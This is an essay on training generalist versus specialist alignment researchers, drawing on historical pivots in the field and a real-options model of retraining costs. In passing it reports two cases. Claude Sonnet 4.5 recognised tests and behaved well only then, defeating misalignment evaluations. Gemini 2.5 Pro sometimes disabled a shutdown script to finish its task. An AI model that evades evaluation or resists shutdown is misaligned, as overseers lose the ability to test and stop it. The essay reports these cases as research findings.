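# Training Generalist or Specialist Alignment Researchers: Which Lets the Field Change Direction?

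## What do "generalist", "specialist" and "field flexibility" mean in alignment research?

Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, and of finding out when they do not. Researchers pursue it through many agendas, which are lines of research with their own questions, methods and tools. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series of surveys of the field, sorts about 800 links. Its small team spent around two hours on each entry and admitted to being specialists in almost none of the field. A companion page, *Orthodox Problems* (2025), counts 24 agendas that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values and six that bear on the difficulty of building a system that does not resist shutdown or modification.

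Four agendas show the range of alignment research. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, to explain its behaviour. Evaluation researchers measure what a model can do and what it tends to do; Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals*, published in January 2024, defines this as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". AI control researchers design monitoring and other safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its overseers. Agent foundations researchers use mathematics and philosophy to study, among other things, when people would be justified in trusting an AI system.

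Any of these agendas may fail, or matter less as AI systems change. Those who fund and train alignment researchers can therefore produce specialists, whose experience is almost entirely in one agenda, or generalists, who have working competence in several agendas but less depth in each. Specialists should get more done while their agenda remains useful, but generalists should be easier to move to other work when the field needs to change direction.

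In the choice above, "generalist" always means a researcher. Writers who drew attention in 2026 to a "generalist" talent gap in AI safety mostly meant people who do no research, such as programme managers, operations staff, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. They say organisations attract plenty of qualified applicants for research posts but very few for these roles. That may well be true, but it concerns the balance between research and the work that supports it, and has no bearing on whether an interpretability researcher should spend six months learning to build evaluations.

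### What a researcher can take along

Roughly speaking, some of what a researcher knows carries over between agendas, namely machine-learning engineering, experimental design, writing, and research taste, which is judgement about which questions to pursue, how to test them and when to stop. The rest is specific to a single agenda and consists of its literature, code and unsolved problems, and whom to ask about them.

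Introductory courses show roughly which skills are general and which are specialised. ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London for people entering technical AI safety, opened its autumn 2026 course with an optional week on neural-network basics. In one later week, participants build a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) and study interpretability with a software library for inspecting such models. In another, they write a benchmark and run it through Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK's AI Security Institute. Each week uses different tools but relies on the same Python, linear algebra and understanding of transformers. Similarly, *New ARENA material*, a set of eight exercise topics released in February 2026, recommends only one prerequisite for all eight, which is building a transformer from scratch. An introduction to interpretability helps with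 some topics, and each takes a day or two.

This is evidence only about how hard it is to get started. After two days of exercises, a competent programmer can replicate a known result but is still far from knowing what result to look for next. Knowing what to look for is mostly specific to a research agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what one branch of interpretability has yet to solve, and its authors work at Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and many other places. Specialists can use the paper as a shared to-do list and its author list as a rough directory of colleagues, but neither would help much with agent foundations.

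Much of a researcher's engineering knowledge would also carry over between interpretability, evaluations and control, which are all experimental work on language models and share the common base that ARENA teaches. That base does not cover every agenda. In MATS's *Summer 2026* programme description, the mentor for an agent foundations project rates an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, with no term for coding. The share of a researcher's knowledge that carries over therefore depends on both the old agenda and the new one, and a figure for one pair of agendas is little guide to another.

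### An example: from interpretability to evaluations

Lawrence Chan changed research agendas. According to Chan's MATS profile, Chan worked on adversarial training and interpretability at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and by January 2023 was working on evaluations of language models at METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. The profile still lists interpretability as one of Chan's main interests. Researchers don't immediately forget an agenda when they leave it, but they can no longer use much of what they know.

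Apollo Research's guide lists the skills that evaluators need, and a METR recruitment page describes the daily work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which its interpretability team published in December 2025, argues that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems.

| What the researcher has | What becomes of it in evaluation work |
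|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Carries over. Evaluators also fine-tune models, run experiments and manage data. |
| Experimental design | Carries over. Most evaluation results have several possible explanations, and someone has to rule them out. |
| Writing | Carries over, for an audience that now includes regulators. |
| Research taste | Carries over in part. A sense for a clean test survives; a sense for which questions are ripe needs rebuilding. |
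| Skill with model internals | Helps with some problems and sits idle on the rest. |
| Interpretability literature and open problems | Mostly idle. |
| Interpretability code | Mostly idle. |
| Contacts | Partly lost. Evaluators sometimes work with governments and AI companies, and a newcomer has to build those ties. |

The researcher also arrives without some of the skills needed. METR's staff design tasks that can show whether a model is dangerous, check them against the performance of human volunteers or contractors, and test how much different techniques for drawing out a model's abilities change the result. At Apollo Research, the work also includes building agents, which are language models with added software that lets them act over many steps. Apollo also stresses a "feeling for the model", an intuition for how a model will react to different prompts, which its staff found hard to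 put into words or to pass between people with different amounts of experience. A newcomer can read a literature in a few weeks, but this sort of knowledge seems to come only from hours of using models.

It is harder to say how much the carried-over part is worth. Google DeepMind's best example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it did, so the tests no longer worked. An interpretability team led by Jack Lindsey, whose members had trained in a different agenda, repaired them. The team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique known as steering. Misaligned behaviour then appeared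 at a rate of roughly 8%.

Interpretability knowledge transferred only in part in this case. Comfort with model internals carried over, but the agenda's most resource-intensive tool added nothing. That tool was sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into more readable parts, and they did no better than a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind picked the example to support a call for interpretability researchers to widen their work, so it is likely to be a favourable one. Lindsey's team also did not have to become evaluators, because the tests already existed and the fault it fixed in them happened to suit its skills.

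A less striking case from the same source may be more typical. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The interpretability team read the model's written reasoning instead of examining its internals, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence. The model then complied every time. The team didn't need interpretability code or literature for this. They used a general habit of comparing competing explanations, which a good evaluator would also have.

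### Two ends of a scale

Few researchers are pure generalists or pure specialists, and training programmes do not usually aim to produce either. In 2023 MATS described choosing and developing people for depth in a specialist field, breadth across organisations and agendas, and taste. Another early MATS post used the phrase "T-model of research" for a wide bar of general knowledge on top of one deep stem. A T-shaped researcher is a specialist who has spent time gaining some breadth, and whether to call them a specialist or a generalist is a matter of degree.

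Whether a researcher counts as a generalist also depends on which agendas they can work in. Someone who can work in both interpretability and evaluations is a generalist if the field needs to move between those two, but close to a beginner if it needs people in agent foundations. Apollo Research recommends a "generalist skillset" to evaluators, meaning a readiness to pick up new techniques and get simple experiments done quickly. Someone who has that skillset but has only worked in evaluations is a specialist by the definitions above, though probably one who would move more easily than most. Apollo Research expected even this kind of breadth to become less valuable as evaluation work matured and the easy questions ran out.

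### Field flexibility and where it comes from

Field flexibility is how quickly a field can move research effort from one agenda to another, and how much output it loses in the process. A fast move can still lose a lot of output, for example if a field reassigns fifty people in a month but they need a year before they can do useful work. A field that instead leaves everyone in place and staffs the new agenda with beginners loses little of its current output, but it may make progress on the new agenda too late.

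The most obvious source of flexibility is researchers who can change agendas. A pivot is a researcher's move to work unlike their earlier work, and retraining time is how long a specialist who changes agenda takes to regain full output. Generalists should need less retraining time because they already have working competence in more areas. But if the field has to move to an agenda that nobody foresaw, no one will have working competence in it, and generalists will have to rely on the same engineering and experimental skills that specialists have. Generalists may still be better at learning a new agenda because they have done it before, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

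A field can also change direction without anyone changing subject, provided it already has specialists in many agendas. Funders send money, computing power and junior staff to the groups that turn out to matter, and those groups grow. But someone must have funded those groups earlier, when they looked less promising. The counts of 24 agendas on specifying values and six on accepting shutdown suggest that coverage is uneven, although they don't show how many people work on each, and one large group may be worth more than several small ones.

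The last source is newcomers, who have no old agenda to leave and whom funders can send where they are needed. Many arrive through a fellowship, a fixed-term, funded programme in which newcomers do research under a mentor. One large fellowship, MATS, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026, more than in any of its earlier programmes. Its fellows work in streams, each built around the agenda of one mentor or team, so the choice of mentors largely determines which agendas gain people. The use of newcomers therefore depends on the supply of specialists, since a programme cannot send thirty fellows into an agenda that only two people can supervise.

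Because these sources can partly replace one another, a field made up entirely of specialists may still be flexible. If its specialists are well spread across agendas and many new researchers join, it may change direction faster than a field of generalists who all know the same three agendas. The choice between the two kinds of training is therefore a question about the whole field, and comparing individual researchers cannot settle it.

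### What breadth costs

The more time a researcher spends on breadth, the less they have for depth, and the reverse is also true. A participant in MATS's 2023 programme wrote in the comments on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* that concentrating on a few areas had left less time for general reading and had plausibly reduced their grasp of the major agendas. This is one person's guess about a period of about two months, but the effect is easy to explain, because agendas keep changing and knowledge of them goes out of date.

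A generalist has to follow the literature of several agendas at once, which takes considerable work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on evaluating capabilities, 13 on models acting autonomously and 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation, and these are only some of the branches of a single agenda. The breadth cost is the share of output a generalist gives up as a result, compared with a specialist working in their own agenda.

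Specialist knowledge can also be wasted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then decided that the technique did not justify the field's level of investment and gave it lower priority. Part of what the team had learned lost its value, though people without that knowledge probably could not have made the decision with any confidence.

A generalist bears the disadvantage of breadth every year, whether or not the field changes direction, while a specialist loses time to retraining only when moving to a new area.

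## How often has alignment research changed direction, and who moved?

Broad training is worthwhile only if the field changes direction and the changes are too large for specialists to follow easily. Alignment research has had at least four well-documented changes of direction since 2020, and they vary greatly in size.

Some changes of direction were only changes of method within an agenda. An interpretability researcher who switches tools is still asking how a network produces its output, reads most of the same papers and knows whom to ask for help. Specialists are probably better placed to make this kind of change, because they know what the old tool failed to do. In a move between agendas, the question changes as well, as it did when Lawrence Chan went from interpretability to evaluations, and generalists should have the advantage.

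### From toy problems to language models, about 2020 to 2023

Until about 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI system capable enough to show the problems that worried them, so they studied substitutes. Some worked on the mathematics of idealised agents. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They built games and small simulated worlds where a badly chosen reward led to visible misbehaviour. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers could then run experiments on systems that answered in ordinary English.

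This changed the questions as well as the methods. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from around the start of 2026, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that language models had unexpectedly turned out to understand human values in an important sense, though they also flatter and deceive. One older theory, which lost priority although no one had refuted it, predicted that training would produce a coherent optimiser inside the network, with its own goals. Kidd thought current models looked more like a messy collection of habits triggered by particular contexts, but allowed that such an optimiser could still appear.

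A training method is the clearest example of something carrying over. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, taught simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which they preferred. A second network learned to predict those preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. In 2022 OpenAI used essentially the same procedure to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and Christiano and Leike worked on that too. They could keep the method and much of their experimental skill, but the robots and games were little use after that, and the work now needed engineers who could train far larger models. Christiano and Leike are prominent researchers, and their method happened to suit language models, so the average researcher probably had a harder time.

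Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that works with a network's internal parts, seem to have been newcomers to alignment. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in 2025, said the branch had grown from "a handful of researchers" to hundreds in five years. If that is roughly right, more than nine in ten of its researchers in 2025 had joined after 2020. Some will have come from other alignment agendas, but the alignment field of 2020 was too small to have supplied most of them.

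Some established researchers moved to this agenda from another one, but a much larger number of new researchers started with it. It is less clear that the theorists moved to it.

### MIRI turns to policy and communication, 2020 to 2024

The best-known employer of theorists was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had spent most of its 24 years on the technical problem of building very capable AI without catastrophe. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. It turned to public awareness and governance in 2023 and announced the new strategy at the start of 2024.

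In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon gave two reasons for the change, neither of them a single research result. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It also thought the release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss the danger, which made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI seem less unlikely. MIRI continued to do research, including some technical alignment work, but gave it lower priority than policy and communication.

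Some of the same people moved. Stewart (2024) recorded in *April 2024 Newsletter* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher, opened the new phase in 2023 with an article in *TIME* and a TED talk. Nate Soares went from chief executive to president, wrote essays and appeared on podcasts. Peter Barnett, who had just co-written a report on why misalignment is the default outcome of training powerful AI, joined a new technical governance team. The team had two members in April 2024 and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. Its work included finding weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies and advising standards bodies, for which a technical background is useful.

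MIRI hired people for much of the remaining work. Lisa Thiergart joined to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications. Stewart, who had taught mathematics and programming and done research at another organisation, joined the communications staff. A reader who welcomed the new strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum had foreseen the difficulty, commenting that MIRI had probably recruited its staff for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and that outreach needs other skills. Knowledge of the arguments and practice in writing carried over, but experience in proving theorems about idealised agents presumably did not help much in dealing with journalists. MIRI's accounts name the people who took up new posts but do not trace the technical staff from the old programme, so they show the successful moves and omit any departures.

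The change was also slow. MIRI's yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, and at the end of 2024 MIRI was still recruiting for its new teams. Spending is a poor measure of output, and these years also included a pandemic and a long reassessment of strategy. Still, MIRI took about four years from its first cuts to start growing again.

For the field as a whole, this was a loss of research effort rather than a change of method or agenda. It is therefore limited evidence on whether to train generalists or specialists, because a researcher with working competence in interpretability, evaluations and control would have been only slightly better prepared to persuade a government than one who knew only agent foundations.

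### Google DeepMind stops trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, 2025

Before Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction, it wrote in a progress update that its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team tracked how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's internal activity from only a few readable parts at a time. Researchers improved that score, but nobody knew what score would be good enough or what an autoencoder with a better score could be used for.

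Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, very simple classifiers that look for one direction in the model's internal activity. The probes did better and took little compute. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving fundamental work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

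Newcomers supplied some of the supporting evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the autoencoders on several tasks, such as identifying misleading correlations and poor-quality data, and matched the autoencoders' results using simple methods without them. Kantamneni and Engels did this work in Nanda's MATS stream, and wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post. They did not rule out other uses for the autoencoders, and Google DeepMind's team still considered them useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

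Up to this point the team had changed only its method, but by December 2025 it had also given up its larger aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a new focus on work that researchers can check against today's models. Each project now needs a "proxy task", something measurable on a current model that stands in for the real goal. For example, to prepare for catching an AI with hidden aims, one group trains a model to have a secret goal, and a second group tries to find the goal without being told what it is. The team starts with the methods that take the least effort and tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working.

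Google DeepMind described the team's new work as broader than mechanistic interpretability. The team had previously used a model's internals to understand it. It now also accepts projects that use internals for other purposes, such as monitoring a model, or that try to understand a model by other means, such as studying only its written answers. Some of these projects would fit just as well under evaluations or control, so the team partly moved to other agendas, though neighbouring ones.

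The same people changed direction in the roughly nine months between the March and December announcements, and they published throughout. They said they expected to keep using their skill with model internals, their patience for long investigations of one odd behaviour, and their habit of testing several explanations against each other. This is the team's own account, but it shows that specialists can change direction without generalists to lead them, at least when the new work is close to their previous work.

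Even the methods that take little effort may not last. The team often started by reading a model's written reasoning, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this reasoning is becoming less informative about what models do. If the trend continues, researchers who came to rely on it will have to change tools again.

Google DeepMind's researchers made this decision for their own team, and they believed that most people in interpretability still preferred curiosity-driven basic science. They also disagreed among themselves about how much of it to keep. One commenter on their post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and that choosing projects by expected impact steers people away from such discoveries. By the same reasoning, a field that changes direction readily on the results of short tests may abandon good ideas too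 early.

### Back to single neurons, 2026

Interpretability researchers may have done this with neurons. A neuron here is a small unit inside a network that produces a single number for each input. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied an image-recognition model through its neurons and the connections between them. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

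The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, studying neurons directly was hopeless, and researchers first had to separate the concepts using sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes, from an outsider's perspective, the enthusiasm of 2023 and tens of millions of dollars in funding, followed by disappointment in 2024 and 2025 as different teams mapped the same model and got different results.

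In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its original evidence and that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V-shaped outline found in both cats and cars. Cammarata had looked at the pictures for this neuron hundreds of times before asking what single thing they might share. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

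Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of neurons, but it studied a different and much older model, GPT-2 XL. Zvi warned in *I Can See Everything* against reading the two figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

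More measurements followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron responses in one part of a newer Qwen model, and the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from text that would make the neuron respond. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

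Researchers disagree about how far this should redirect the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. Nanda also worried that understanding neurons one at a time does not reveal everything they might do in combination. Results on practical tasks are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than trained classifiers on a very similar task in 2025. But neurons need no extra training or labels, so they take less work to try.

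This is a change of method within an agenda. Researchers are still asking the question that Olah and colleagues asked in 2020, and nearly all of a specialist's knowledge still applies, including some that had seemed obsolete. The researchers had different backgrounds. Cammarata had helped start the work on neurons, accepted the case against it, and later returned to it. Jasmine Shone did the Anthropic work as a fellow in the company's programme for newcomers. Some researchers had never stopped studying neurons. Tigges and colleagues list studies from nearly every year between 2021 and 2026 and describe their own as a continuation. If everyone had moved to sparse autoencoders in 2023, the return to neurons would probably have been slower.

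### How much four episodes can support

Four changes in nearly seven years is about one every twenty months, but only the arrival of language models required many alignment researchers to learn a new agenda. Google DeepMind's turn required it in part, for one team. MIRI's staff left for other kinds of work, and interpretability researchers who return to neurons are using a different tool on the same question. By this count, a large part of the field has moved to new questions only once since 2020, which is too few times to estimate a reliable rate. That change came from outside the field, when AI companies built a new kind of system.

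The selection also favors prominent groups that publicly explained their changes. An agenda that its researchers quietly abandoned would have left no announcement to find, so the true number of changes is likely higher. Starting from known changes also leaves out the agendas that continued as before, which are relevant to deciding how to train a newcomer.

A few cases can still rule out strong claims. The Google DeepMind team redirected itself in under a year, which shows that specialists can change direction. But an organisation cannot always rely on its existing staff to make a change, since MIRI had to hire. The main difference between the two seems to be how far the new work was from the old, although MIRI was also a small nonprofit that had lost confidence in its whole line of research, which would slow any organisation down.

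None of these groups measured its research output before and after the change. Google DeepMind's team thought its new approach was already more promising than the old one, but it may still have lost months of work while switching.

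## When is flexibility worth its cost in output?

Specialists seem able to manage short moves between agendas, and long moves have been rare, but no one has measured how much research is lost in either kind of move. A small model based on real options, an idea from finance, can still show which quantities matter and roughly how large they would have to be for flexibility to be worthwhile.

### Paying now for the right to choose later

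An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do a specified thing later at a specified cost. Someone who buys an option on a share pays a small sum today. If the share price rises, they use the option, and if it falls, they lose only that sum. Myers coined the term "real option" in 1977 for similar rights over things such as factories and patents (Trigeorgis and Reuer, 2017, *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*). One type is the option to switch, which a company with factories in several countries has because it can move production between them when exchange rates change.

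Training a researcher in two agendas gives a funder the option to switch between them. The researcher produces less than a specialist would, but can skip retraining if the field has to change direction. Trigeorgis and Reuer explain that an option to wait has no value if there is no uncertainty or if the decision is easy to reverse. Much the same is true of breadth. If everyone knew which agenda would succeed, funders would train specialists in it, and if specialists could change agendas immediately, funders would have no reason to pay for generalists.

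Bhattacharya and Wright (2004), in *Options for Human Capital Acquisition*, applied the idea of options to skills. Most of their examples are ways for a firm to postpone a commitment, such as hiring temporary staff or taking on interns before offering permanent jobs. They also point out that a firm never owns its employees' skills, because employees can leave. A funder of alignment research has even less control. It can pay for someone to learn a second agenda, but the researcher decides whether to switch to it later.

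*Establishing the Value of Flexibility Created by Training* puts a money value on such an option, using the Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price financial options, and a case from mobile telecommunications. It recommends this sort of training in fast-growing markets based on emerging technology, which describes AI well. However, the method relies on valuing the commercial projects that the trained staff would work on, and most alignment research has no revenue to value. Counting years of research is cruder but doesn't need prices.

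### A model with two agendas

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two agendas, A and B. Each agenda has a 50% chance of being the right one, and only work on the right agenda counts. Everyone learns which agenda is right after two years, and three years remain after that.

A specialist produces one unit of research a year. A specialist who changes agenda produces nothing for *r* years, then returns to one unit a year. A generalist produces 0.85 units a year in either agenda, 15% less than a specialist, and can switch immediately. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the real field.

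In a field of specialists, 50 researchers work in each agenda. The 50 in the right agenda produce 50 × 2 = 100 units that count before the answer arrives and 50 × 3 = 150 afterwards. The other 50 have to retrain, which leaves each of them 3 − *r* years of useful work, so together they produce 150 − 50*r* units. The field's total is therefore 400 − 50*r*.

If all 100 are generalists, also split evenly, the 50 working on the right agenda produce 50 × 0.85 × 2 = 85 units before the answer arrives. All 100 can then work on the right agenda, producing 100 × 0.85 × 3 = 255 units, for a total of 340.

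The two fields produce the same amount when 50*r* = 60, so the generalist field produces more if a specialist loses more than 1.2 years of output to retraining. The 60 is the total output lost to breadth, with 15 units lost before the answer and 45 after it. In return, 50 people avoid retraining. Most of the loss falls in the last three years, when the field already knows which agenda is right and no longer needs breadth.

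Generalists could respond by dropping the losing agenda and concentrating on the right one. Suppose they stay at 0.85 for one more year and then reach full output. They produce 85 units before the answer, 85 in the year after it and 200 in the last two years, for a total of 370. Breadth then reduces output by only 30 units, and the break-even falls to 0.6 years, or about seven months. The break-even therefore depends heavily on how quickly generalists can specialise, which a training programme could affect.

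| Field of 100 researchers (illustrative) | Total if A is right | Total if B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 50 in each agenda | 400 − 50*r* | 400 − 50*r* | 400 − 50*r* |
| Specialists, all in A | 500 | 300 − 100*r* | 400 − 50*r* |
| Generalists who stay generalists | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Generalists who specialise after the answer | 370 | 370 | 370 |

A field that puts every specialist in agenda A produces the same output on average as one that splits them, but with far more risk. If *r* is one year, the split field produces 350 units whichever agenda is right, while the concentrated field produces either 500 or 200. Most funders would presumably prefer the split, but they might not if research on an agenda only becomes useful above some large total, say 450 units, because only the concentrated field could reach it.

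### What moves the break-even

The result does not depend on the particular numbers above. If *b* is the breadth cost, *t* the years before the answer and *s* the years after it, generalists who stay generalists do better when

*r* > *b* × (*t* + 2*s*).

With a breadth cost of 15%, two years before and three after, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 years. The break-even would be 0.4 years if the breadth cost were 5% and 2.4 years if it were 30%. AI assistance may reduce both the breadth cost and retraining time, but halving both would not change the choice.

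A longer period after the answer favours specialists because they retrain only once, while generalists lose output to their breadth every year. For generalists who specialise a year after the answer, the condition is *r* > *b* × (*t* + 2), which does not depend on the time remaining. An answer can also come too late for anyone to use it. If the whole period is still five years and fewer than about ten and a half months remain when the answer arrives, generalists who stay generalists cannot catch up, however long specialists take to retrain.

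Real researchers return to full output gradually, not all at once after a year of producing nothing. Someone whose output rises steadily from zero to its full level over two years loses one year's work in total, which counts as *r* = 1 in the model. With that kind of recovery, generalists who stay generalists do better only if specialists need more than 2.4 years to get back to full output. The model also favors generalists because it includes no delay when they move. If each of them lost three months reading recent papers and finding collaborators when they moved, the first break-even would rise from 1.2 to about 1.4 years.

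Studies of other sciences have mostly measured the loss from changing subject as a drop in impact, which does not translate directly into *r*. Within alignment, Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept publishing while it changed direction in 2025, so it probably lost much less than 1.2 years of output per person, and perhaps less than 0.6. On these illustrative inputs, a loss that small would not have justified training generalists. A move from agent foundations to evaluations might justify it, since much less carries over.

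The model also assumes that nobody can tell in advance which agenda is more likely to be right. If A instead has a 70% chance of being right, and all specialists and generalists therefore start there, the break-even rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years. At 80%, generalists lose on average even if specialists in the wrong agenda never manage to retrain.

Gervais, Livshits and Meh (2008), in *Uncertainty and the specificity of human capital*, found a similar pattern in a model of a whole economy. Young workers in their model choose between skills that only one firm can use and general skills that are less productive but equally useful in every firm. When a firm hires, it has a good or bad signal about its future productivity. More precise signals lead to higher output and, under certain conditions, to more specialists. If the signals then become uninformative, output falls, most of all in economies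 whose signals had been the most precise.

Gervais and colleagues suggest that this may help explain Japan's long period of growth and the long stagnation that followed, because Japanese workers' skills were unusually tied to one employer. They use Japan to illustrate their model, not to test it. Their specialists also can't retrain for another firm, which is a harsher limit than any alignment researchers face. But the mechanism seems relevant to a young field. Funders could be right to train specialists while the leading agenda looks secure, and still find the field poorly prepared to change direction when that agenda stops looking secure.

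Unlike a good early forecast, reliable information that arrives later favours generalists. In the case with even odds, specialists who stay split between the agendas and ignore the news after two years produce 250 units for certain. Generalists who follow the news and remain generalists produce 340 if it is correct and 85 if it is wrong, so they do better on average only if it is correct more than about 65% of the time. Research news is often not that clear. When sparse autoencoders disappointed, for instance, researchers on the same team still disagreed about how much basic interpretability work to keep. The case for breadth therefore depends on the field being bad at predicting which agenda will succeed but good at recognising the successful one fairly soon afterwards.

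### When the new agenda has few places

So far, we have assumed that the right agenda can take everyone who switches to it. In practice, it may lack mentors, computing power or good questions, and a sudden influx might slow down the people already working on it.

Suppose that the right agenda can absorb only 20 newcomers during the last three years. In a field of 100 specialists, split evenly as before, the 50 who were in the right agenda all along produce 250 units and the 20 newcomers produce 20 × (3 − *r*), for a total of 310 − 20*r*. In a field of 100 generalists, the original 50 produce 212.5 units and the 20 who move produce 51, for a total of 263.5. Generalists now produce more only if *r* is above about 2.3 years.

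A mixed field needs 20 generalists in each agenda, because nobody knows which group will have to move. The other 60 people can be specialists. This field produces 286 units, which is more than a field of specialists produces if *r* is above 1.2 years, the same break-even as before. It always produces 22.5 units more than a field of generalists, where the extra 60 generalists would give up output for flexibility they could never use.

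Without the limit on newcomers, each additional generalist changes output by the same amount, so the best field is all generalists or all specialists. With the limit, a mixed field is best over a wide range of retraining times. If *r* is two years, for example, specialists produce 270 units, generalists 263.5 and the mixed field 286. Trigeorgis and Reuer note that a firm usually holds several real options at once and that using one can change the value of the others. Similarly, the value to a funder of training one more generalist depends on how many others can already make the same move and how many of them the new agenda could use.

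*The Efficiency-Quality Trade-Off of Cross-Trained Workers* also supports a mixture of specialists and flexible workers, based on a model of a service business such as a call centre. Flexible workers keep queues short but may not do any one task often enough to become good at it. Specialists can also get too little practice if they spend too much time waiting for work. In small systems where workers improve quickly with experience, a mixed staff does significantly better than either extreme. Specialists tend to be the better choice in large systems where workers learn quickly, and flexible workers in small systems where they learn slowly. These results do not carry over directly to alignment researchers, who rarely have to wait for customers, but they do suggest that a growing field could reasonably become more specialised over time.

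### Factories that make two products each

A researcher who knows two agendas can work anywhere in a field that has only two. In a field with ten, the same flexibility would require knowing all ten, which would reduce the researcher's output much more. If each agenda after the first took another 15% of a researcher's output, someone covering all ten would have no time left for research. The practical question is how much of the benefit of flexibility a field can get from researchers who each know only two agendas.

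Car makers faced a similar problem. They had to decide which plants could build which vehicles one to three years before production started. Sales forecasts made at that stage had historically been wrong by about 40% on average. In *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (1991), William Jordan of General Motors and Stephen Graves of MIT studied how flexible a company should make its plants. They simulated ten plants and ten products. Each plant could make 100 units, and expected demand for each product was also 100 units, but actual demand varied independently between 20 and 180. After seeing demand, the company divided production among its plants to sell as much as possible.

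The paper compared several ways of assigning products to plants. A "link" is one plant's ability to make one product. In the best of the cheap arrangements, the links form one closed chain through all the plants and products. Plant 1 makes products J and A, plant 2 makes A and B, plant 3 makes B and C, and so on.

| Arrangement | Links | Expected sales | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
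| One product per plant | 10 | 853 | 0% |
| Two products per plant, in five separate chains | 20 | 896 | 43% |
| One chain with its last link missing | 19 | 929 | 75% |
| One closed chain, two products per plant | 20 | 950 | 96% |
| Every plant makes every product | 100 | 954 | 100% |

Ten well-chosen extra links gave almost as much benefit as ninety. The chain works because spare capacity can pass along it. If demand for A is high and demand for G is low, the plant that normally makes G can take over some of a neighbouring product, which frees capacity at the next plant, and so on until a plant that can make A has room to make more of it. No plant has to be able to make both A and G. The five short chains have as many links but achieve less than half the gain, because capacity cannot move from one chain to another.

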